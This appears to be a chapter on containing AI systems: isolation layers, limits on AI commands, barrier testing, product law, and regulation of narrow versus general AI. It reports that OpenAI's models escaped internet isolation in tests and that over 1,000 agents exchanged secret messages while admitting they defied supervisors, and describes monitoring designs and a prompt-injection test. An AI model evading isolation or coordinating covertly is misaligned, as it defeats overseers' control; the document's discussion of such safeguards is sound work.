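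The Stuxnet worm showed that disconnecting a plant's network makes an attack harder but not impossible. The attackers couldn't steer the worm from outside, so they had to learn in advance exactly which equipment the plant used and build every step of the attack into the program. Few organisations could do that in 2010. A very capable AI might make such planning much easier, but it would still need someone to carry the program inside, and it couldn't correct its mistakes once the program was there. A plant can reduce the remaining risk by controlling what people carry in.

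### Limiting what each AI may command

The hospital's assistant has a legitimate connection to the timetable, so a firewall won't stop it from cancelling every operation. An ordinary program outside the model could, for example, let the assistant move an operation but not delete one, allow at most 20 changes an hour, and require a person's approval for any change affecting the next 24 hours. Devices can also have their own limits. A pump that won't deliver a dose above a fixed maximum is safer no matter who or what sends the command.

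*Distributional AGI Safety* applies the same idea to whole markets of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose running such a market inside an isolation layer, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through vetted gateways. A person would have to approve an agent's output before it had any effect outside, such as making a payment, sending a message or running a program on a real machine.

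The market would also have internal barriers. Each agent would register a role, such as "data analyst", which would determine which tools the agent could use and which parts of a database it could read. An agent that runs programs could call one that handles data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange, would slow or stop the agents if their activity suddenly surged. The agents would not be told how the monitoring works, to make it harder to evade.

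Tomašev and colleagues admit that isolation makes the agents less useful, since their value comes from affecting the real world. But every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. Complete isolation would protect people best, but the researchers think a "permeable" layer, with every channel defined and watched, is more practical. The options for the hospital's assistant might look like this.

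| Isolation | What the assistant can do | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Draft a timetable from copied data | Drafts go out of date, and staff enter every change |
| A person approves every change | Work from current data | Delay and a lot of staff time |
| A person approves only changes within 24 hours | Make most changes at once | Less protection against a bad change further ahead |
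| None | Make every change at once | No protection |

If the assistant proposes 300 changes a day and each takes two minutes to check, approving them all takes ten hours. If only 20 fall within the next 24 hours, approving those takes 40 minutes. The 24-hour rule also avoids relying on an AI to judge which changes are important.

The design uses several barriers in case one fails, but as with separate AI systems, extra barriers help much less if they share a weakness. For example, if one administrator's password controls both the gateway and the firewall, a thief needs only that password and a careless approver to get through.

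The isolation layer is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying it first on narrow, well-defined uses. It has to withstand the agents inside it as well as intruders from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal security tests in July 2026, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. For very capable agents, hardware barriers such as one-way gateways are therefore worth the inconvenience, and any dangerous equipment is safest on a network the agents have no route to.

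### Testing the barriers

Segmentation makes testing manageable. If the hospital has five segments, traffic could cross between them in 5 × 4 = 20 directions, and a tester can try all of them in a day. Each kind of barrier also has its own signs of failure.

| Barrier | Sign that it has failed | How to find out sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | A device answers from a segment that should be out of reach | Scan every segment from every other one |
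| Allow-list that is too loose | Often none, since everything still works | Try to reach a forbidden address from the device |
| Allow-list that is too strict | A device stops working, perhaps only during an update or a breakdown | Force a restart, an update and a switch to the backup before enforcing the list |
| Declared traffic rules | The declared model doesn't match the device on the shelf | Compare the declaration with purchase records |
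| One-way gateway | Gaps in the numbered messages, or any reply at all | Try to send something backwards |
| Physical disconnection | Screens disagree with a separate instrument | Look for hidden radios and modems, and compare the software with a clean copy |
| Limits on an AI's commands | The log contains commands nobody asked for | Put a harmless instruction in a test email and see whether the AI obeys |

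Barriers are most dangerous when nobody notices that they have failed. An allow-list that is too loose can stay that way for years because, unlike one that is too strict, it doesn't annoy anyone into fixing it.

Logs help only if somebody collects them before anything goes wrong. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that 30% of Dragos's cases in 2025 began with operating staff noticing something odd rather than with an alert. In many of those cases, nobody had recorded the data needed to tell whether an attack was under way. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have monitoring in place. In 56% of its own test break-ins, the testers misused tools already installed on the network without setting off an alarm. A good place to keep logs is behind a one-way gateway, where an intruder can add to them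 but can't erase them.

The staff need to test again after every update, because updates can open new connections. For example, an update can add an AI assistant and a link to the maker's cloud to a television that was safe last month. The staff also need to decide in advance which connections to cut first in an emergency and work out what will happen physically when they do. Disconnecting a pump's control server is sensible only if the pump carries on safely without it. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* lists a response plan that considers physical consequences as one of five critical controls for industrial networks.

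### What product law requires

As of December 2026, the UK, the European Union and the United States all have rules or programmes to get manufacturers to make connected products secure, but none requires anyone to keep AI systems separate.

The UK's rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists three security requirements. Makers may not use universal default or easily guessed passwords. They must also publish how to report a security problem and the minimum time they will supply updates. The password rule addresses the weakness that the Mirai botnet used. The rules cover consumer products but exclude medical devices, smart meters, electric car chargers and most laptops.

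The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It covers hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. It is taking effect in stages:

- **10 December 2024.** The Act entered into force.
- **11 September 2026.** Makers had to start reporting severe incidents and any weakness that attackers are already using, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that they have 24 hours to do so.
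- **11 December 2027.** Most of the other duties begin, including the security requirements for products.

A product that goes on sale before the last date is generally exempt from the security requirements unless its maker substantially modifies it later, so many homes will contain exempt devices for years. The reporting duty does apply to these older products, even after the maker has stopped supporting them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

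Some of those requirements help with separation indirectly. Makers will have to limit the ways an attacker can reach a product, and reduce the harm the product can do to the services of other devices and networks. But the requirements apply to one product at a time. A company could sell a secure camera, lock and assistant, and the law would not stop a customer from letting the assistant control the other two.

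The American scheme, the Cyber Trust Mark, is a voluntary label for consumer devices. No product carries it yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the scheme through outside organisations that will decide which products qualify. In August 2026 those organisations had only conditional approval and couldn't grant labels, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that at the end of October the FCC still had to settle the security requirements and tests, though the commissioner in charge hopes to see labels on products in 2027.

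The American scheme's label covers a device together with the app and servers it needs, but not components from other companies that the maker doesn't control. If the owner of a labeled lock links it to another company's AI assistant, the label doesn't cover the assistant, even though the assistant can open the door.

### Who could enforce separation

Hardly anyone will list the connections in their home or write firewall rules, but owners can still leave the washing machine offline and put cheap devices on the guest network. Router suppliers, often internet providers, could do much more. They could turn on network segments by default and build in the program that reads device makers' traffic files, which Lotto and colleagues describe in *FIDEM* as common practice. But a router can't control links between cloud accounts, so the assistant's maker would have to restrict those. By default, it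 could prevent the same assistant from both reading strangers' emails and opening the front door. It has little commercial reason to do so, because customers buy an assistant to connect things, and no product rule in force requires it. Without new law, separation is therefore least likely in homes.

A hospital has its own network staff and can follow the whole procedure. It can also refuse to buy pumps or scanners whose makers won't declare what traffic they need or won't let the hospital close the remote account. Its main constraint is that a barrier can hurt patients. If a new rule blocks a pump's alarm, the nurse may not learn that the pump has stopped. Clinical staff therefore have to take part in the tests, and they need a way to override a rule in an emergency. The system should log each override. The UK, EU and American product schemes all leave medical devices to other rules, so the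 medical regulator is the natural authority to demand separation where a hospital doesn't insist on it.

A power grid is the easiest of the three to regulate, because a small number of operators already answer to a regulator. In North America, binding reliability standards require the more important facilities to keep their control systems inside a defined electronic perimeter and to block any traffic across it that they haven't permitted. These rules apply to the operator's network rather than to each product, so they restrict an AI system as they would any other program. They work less well at the edges of the grid, where wind farms, solar installations and similar small sources are numerous and many are unstaffed, so their owners depend on remote connections. In December 2025 attackers targeted Polish energy infrastructure in what Dragos calls the first major coordinated attack on such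 sites at scale. A grid operator could refuse to connect a site until it passes a separation test, and could install equipment there that limits how fast the site's output can change, whatever commands arrive over the network.

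## Keeping systems narrow under competition and law

A company can build a narrow system, show that it is narrow and isolate it, and still lose its customers to a rival with a general one. Narrow systems will stay common only if they are good or cheap enough to compete, or if the law restricts general systems.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known argument that limited systems lose out is about autonomy, not breadth. Karnofsky had proposed AI that gives advice and leaves people to act on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents will beat such tools because they don't have to wait for people, and because the freedom to act makes them more intelligent.

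The point about time rests on Amdahl's law, a rule for how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a trading program and the person who checks its orders each take half the time a trade needs. However fast the program becomes, the person's half remains, so trades can never be more than twice as fast. In general,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the person's share of the time.

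A firm that removes the person avoids this limit but loses someone who might have noticed a fault. In 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen found this unsurprising, since no firm of that kind could stay profitable with many people in the loop.

People can also stop adding anything useful. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and people picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

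The claim about intelligence is more surprising. Branwen uses "action" very broadly, for any choice a system makes about its own computation, its training or the world:

- While it works on a question, a system can concentrate on the important parts, spend longer on the hard ones or look something up.
- While it learns, it can choose which examples to learn from.
- While it designs a new network, it can try different structures and settings.
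- In the world, it can run experiments and learn from the results.

A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it must find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it needs roughly a thousand tests. If it can choose, it tests 500 first, then 250 or 750, and keeps halving the range, so ten tests are enough. Acting also let AlphaGo explore positions that didn't appear in the human games it learned from. It reached professional level by predicting people's moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

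Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about planning. If someone asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

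### How the argument has held up

Branwen was right that companies would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, gives the commercial reason, which is that users want them. AI research is now one example. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

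Amdahl's law also limits what this achieves. If that 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain may be larger, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI used in research.

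The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck. He thinks AI will take over any work that somebody can specify as a task, but people will still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. These companies release products only moderately faster than before, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

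The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Today's leading models first learn by predicting text, as Branwen's tools do, and gain much of their knowledge at that stage. Later training with rewards has greatly improved their mathematics and programming. This fits the essay fairly well, since Branwen called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

However, most of the actions on Branwen's list affect nothing outside the computer. Letting a program choose its own training examples doesn't give it access to a bank account. Developers can therefore get much of the extra intelligence without allowing harmful actions, which considerably weakens the case against tools.

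AI tools that leave decisions to people also stay in use where the delay for human review matters little. The US National Hurricane Center issues a full forecast every six hours, so its forecasters can take a few minutes to weigh the predictions of DeepMind's model. A high-frequency trading firm can't wait minutes for someone to review a model's output before it trades.

The argument also doesn't show that agents must be general. A Waymo car is a narrow agent, and learning contract law would not improve its driving. But broad skills help an agent look things up online, use outside software and design networks, so they become more useful as developers give the agent more freedom.

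### Whether specialists perform better

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialized AI systems will outcompete general ones. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. With finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same energy over many. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which improving at one task makes the system worse at another. Their leading example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and they argue that the same AI should not also fold laundry.

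The theorem is weaker support than it looks because it averages over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, whereas the jobs people pay for have a lot in common. For example, reading a contract and reading a medical record both require English. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and they present no new head-to-head tests.

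Their conclusion is also less reassuring for safety than "specialization" sounds. They allow that a broad model can match a specialist if it sends each question to a specialised part of itself. Such a model is efficient for the reasons they give, but it still has all its abilities in one place. They also want researchers to aim for a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and they would measure success by how fast it learns. A system that learns anything quickly is about as far from narrow as possible by the relearning test.

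Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA made a more practical argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). An agent mostly sends its language model small, repetitive requests, such as turning a sentence into a command in a fixed format. A model with about 7 billion parameters can handle many of these, and costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They estimated that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the requests in three existing agent programs. They propose recording the requests an agent sends to its large model, grouping similar ones, and fine-tuning a small model for each group. A small language model is weaker than a large one, but it usually isn't narrow, because it can still discuss many subjects.

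Direct comparisons favour different sides in different fields.

Specialised systems are clearly better than chat models at forecasting the weather. A chat model doesn't compute a forecast from raw atmospheric measurements, so if someone asks it about a hurricane, it looks up a forecast that a specialised system produced. But some breadth within the field helps. *A foundation model for the Earth system* (Bodnar et al., 2025) describes Aurora, a Microsoft model trained on more than a million hours of varied data about the atmosphere and oceans. After fine-tuning, it beat established forecasting systems on air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. Aurora is broader than a hurricane model, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

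In medicine, by contrast, two studies found that specialized systems usually did no better than general models. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) compared general language models with versions trained further on medical text. When each model first saw three worked examples, the medical version was better in about 12% of comparisons, worse in 38%, and tied in the rest. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) tested two products that doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all general models, did better than both. However, the questions came from public tests, and a doctor may care more about whether an answer cites reliable literature.

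Specialized AI systems can quickly fall behind general ones, as happened in competitive programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version of its o1 model trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Using a strategy that engineers designed for choosing which answers to submit, the model scored 213 points under the contest's rules. The company's next general model, o3, later scored 396 on the same problems without such a strategy, enough for a gold medal. o3 was also newer and stronger, but customers make the same comparison whenever a new general model comes out.

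Specialized systems do well when the input is not language and data is plentiful. In jobs that depend on language and reasoning, general models tend to overtake them as the general models improve. These are also the jobs for which it is hardest to build a truly narrow system.

### How long a cheaper specialist stays cheaper

A specialist that is no better may still survive if it costs less. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents.

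Suppose a specialist does a job for a tenth of what a general model costs, and its own cost never changes. The general model catches up after *t* years, where

13ᵗ = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.90 years, or about 11 months.

Even a specialist that is 100 times cheaper loses its lead after about 22 months.

The specialist's cost will probably fall too, since cheaper chips and better software help both kinds of system. If that cost falls *k*-fold a year, the specialist's lead lasts log 10 ÷ log(13 ÷ *k*) years.

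| Yearly fall in the specialist's cost | How long a tenfold lead lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| 2-fold | 15 months |
| 5-fold | 29 months |
| 10-fold | Nearly 9 years |
| 13-fold | Indefinitely |

The maker can keep up by rebuilding the specialised system every year on the newest small general model, or by training it on examples produced by a large general model. The first method may keep the price low, but it produces a general model with a specialised job. The second can produce a narrow system if the examples cover only one task and the developer trains a new network on them. That works for sorting X-rays but much less well for answering patients, who can ask about anything. Commercial pressure may therefore keep specialised products on the market but remove the narrowness that made them safer.

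Keeping systems narrow could also raise some costs. The developer of a general model spreads the cost of training over millions of customers, while the developer of a narrow model may have only a few hundred and must still pay for new data, tests and repairs.

Once both systems are cheap, though, the difference in price can be too small to justify switching. Imagine a hospital that sorts a million referral letters a year. The general model costs 10 cents a letter and the specialist one cent, so the specialist saves $90,000 a year. Two years later, at Epoch's rate, the general model costs about $600 a year for all the letters, while the specialist still costs $10,000 if its maker hasn't improved it. Switching would save $9,400 a year, which might not cover the cost of testing and approving the replacement. A specialist already in use can therefore stay in place for years after it stops being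 the cheapest choice, although the maker of a new one would find it much harder to win a first customer.

### Microsoft after its promise

Microsoft has promoted specialised systems while also building general models. In November 2025 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman argued that superintelligence confined to particular domains would be easier to contain. But in August the company had begun public tests of MAI-1-preview, a general language model trained on about 15,000 high-end chips, and in October it had agreed new terms with OpenAI that left it free to pursue AGI on its own.

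By August 2026, using general models for specialized work was well established. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviewed Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, about building the company's own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Farhadi described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. The diagnostic system MAI-DxO also runs on general models.

Building a general model first and specialised versions afterwards makes commercial sense. In an invented example, a broad base model costs 100 units to build and one unit to tune for each industry, while a separate specialist system costs 20 units to build from scratch. Serving five industries costs 100 units with separate systems and 105 with a shared base. Serving six costs 120 with separate systems and 106 with a shared base, and each further industry adds 20 units to the first total and one to the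 second. Any company that wants to serve many industries faces much the same choice.

Microsoft had publicly argued for domain-specific systems and had the money to build them from scratch. If even Microsoft builds general models first, companies without its reasons for caution are unlikely to start with narrow ones unless a law or a large customer requires it. However, one company's choice doesn't determine what others will do, and the planned healthcare model could still turn out to be narrower.

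### Legal lines based on computation

The EU's AI Act already distinguishes general-purpose models from others. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines treat training with more than 10²³ operations as only a sign of this. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then test for such risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

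These rules don't ban general models, and they do little to reward narrow ones beyond sparing them some paperwork. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Hardly any fine-tuning uses close to that much, so most of the responsibility stays with the developer of the base model.

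Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* goes much further, proposing a ban on training any AI system with more than 10²⁷ operations and on running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The second limit corresponds to about 100,000 modern data-centre chips, which would reach the first limit in about 116 days if they all worked at full speed on one training run. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would exempt systems that clearly lack one of the three.

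Computation is fairly easy to count, because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. But a limit on computation would restrict a system's size without making it narrow. It would ban a model above the limit that could only forecast weather, while allowing a general model just below it.

The limit also allows more capable systems as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years 10²⁷ operations will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ today. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold ability steady, and companies that had invested in larger systems would resist every reduction.

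### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping American proposal, a ban on artificial superintelligence, on 23 September 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office gives recent security failures as the reason, above all the July escape of OpenAI's models from isolation. More than 1,000 agents took part and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked.

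The bill draws several different lines. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes two definitions of superintelligence, either of which is enough for a permanent ban:

- a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks
- a system capable of working out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then of doing it

A further provision would immediately halt work on "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, but there it brings extra duties rather than a halt.

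Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, is stricter. Under it, a system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks to be banned, and the ban also covers any system that somebody can "easily" modify to do so. A medical assistant fine-tuned to answer only medical questions might escape a ban based on what it does now, but not one that also counts what it would do after a little more training. The relearning ratio would be one way to measure "easily", though a court would need a specific threshold.

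The bill's broadest restriction covers "precursor" traits, which, according to Reason, it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even inside their own company. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Stan, the bill's official summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

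Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in their own announcement that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two of the traits the bill covers. Schlangen also objects that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The maximum prison sentence is 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

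Schlangen's reading is convincing. With AI doing 26% of Anthropic's research work under light supervision, a prosecutor could easily argue that the company's models automate some of that research. The words "greatly accelerate" weaken the defence that the trait requires automating the whole process, which no model yet does. The sponsors may not mind, since they want to stop the leading companies from continuing on their present course.

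Under the plan, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let existing models continue in a reduced form. But the unlearning experiments showed that an ability removed from a finished model is often easy to restore. The department would have to either accept removals that may be easy to reverse or require companies to train new models without the dangerous abilities.

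Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects that the bill would deprive the country of benefits. He argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Some of those benefits would remain because the ban would not apply to most weather and protein models. Most of the loss would come from general models, which are behind much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming.

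Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A ban in one country would also leave companies elsewhere free to build general systems and sell their products abroad, which would keep competitive pressure on narrow systems. The sponsors therefore want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

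### The lines applied to three systems

It is easier to compare these rules by applying them to particular systems. Take DeepMind's hurricane model, which almost certainly needed far less than 10²⁵ operations, and two invented examples:

- A legal assistant that a company fine-tuned with 10²² operations from a general model, whose developer had used 5 × 10²⁵ to train it.
- A network of four narrow programs that automates AI research. One designs neural networks, another selects training data, another runs tests and another interprets the results. Each took 10²² operations to train, and an ordinary program passes the work between them.

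| Legal line | Hurricane model | Legal assistant | Research network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose category | Outside | Base model inside, with the extra duties for systemic risk | Outside |
| Aguirre's limits on computation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The bill's pause at 10²⁵ operations | Unaffected | Paused | Unaffected |
| The bill's ban on precursor traits | Unaffected | Probably banned | Probably banned |

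None of the four lines restricts the hurricane model, so none would force a genuinely narrow and harmless system off the market. The sponsors' summary contains no explicit exemption for narrow systems, but the hurricane model would be allowed without one.

The rules differ most on the legal assistant. EU law requires the developer of its base model to test for systemic risks, Aguirre's limits allow the assistant, and the bill would probably ban it. The law firm using it might also be breaking the law, because the bill covers possession and deployment. That would give the firm a strong incentive to switch to something narrower, but it might find nothing narrow that works as well, because a system trained only on legal texts would handle clients' questions poorly.

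The research network shows a weakness in rules that count computation. Its four programs together needed only 4 × 10²² operations, less than half the EU's rough threshold for a single general-purpose model. The EU category also covers individual models rather than networks of them, though other parts of the AI Act might apply to what people use the network for. Aguirre's limits would apply to such a network only if it ran on an enormous number of chips and the law treated it as one system. A patchwork AGI could fall outside both rules in the same way.

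The bill does cover the network, because a system can have the first trait without being broad. If each program greatly accelerates AI research on its own, each might be illegal even before anyone connects them. The bill would therefore make Drexler's plan, in which narrow services improve AI step by step, a crime in the United States. A network of narrow programs that only designed drugs would not have that trait, and would be legal unless it counted as a single "system" that met one of the definitions of superintelligence.

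### Regulating the process instead of the system

Narayanan suggests a different target for regulation, the closed loop in which AI builds better AI without meaningful human involvement. He considers this loop more important than thresholds for computation, superintelligence or harm, and easier to regulate. People don't need to take part in every task, as long as someone can understand what is happening and step in at enough points in the process. Human involvement slows AI research, but it also helps people stay in control of it.

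In an interview released on 11 November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support, Reason reports.

Such a law would not cover the hurricane model or the legal assistant. It would cover the research network if nobody directed the work, but not if researchers chose the aim of each round of improvements. It fits networks better than the other lines do because it applies regardless of how general the parts are or how many operations each one needed. It would not keep ordinary products narrow, so it suits a government that worries about runaway progress more than one that wants AI systems to stay specialized.

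Enforcing it would be difficult because the loop runs inside a company's own data centres. The 26% figure is Anthropic's own, and the chart it comes from still shows zero for the highest level of automation. Narayanan found it unclear what that level would look like in practice.

A company could also technically comply with the law by having an employee click "approve" at the end of each round. Branwen describes how operational pressure was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps. The law would have to require more than a signature, such as a record of what the reviewer examined and how long the review took. It could also let inspectors occasionally insert a flawed proposal to see whether anyone rejects it.
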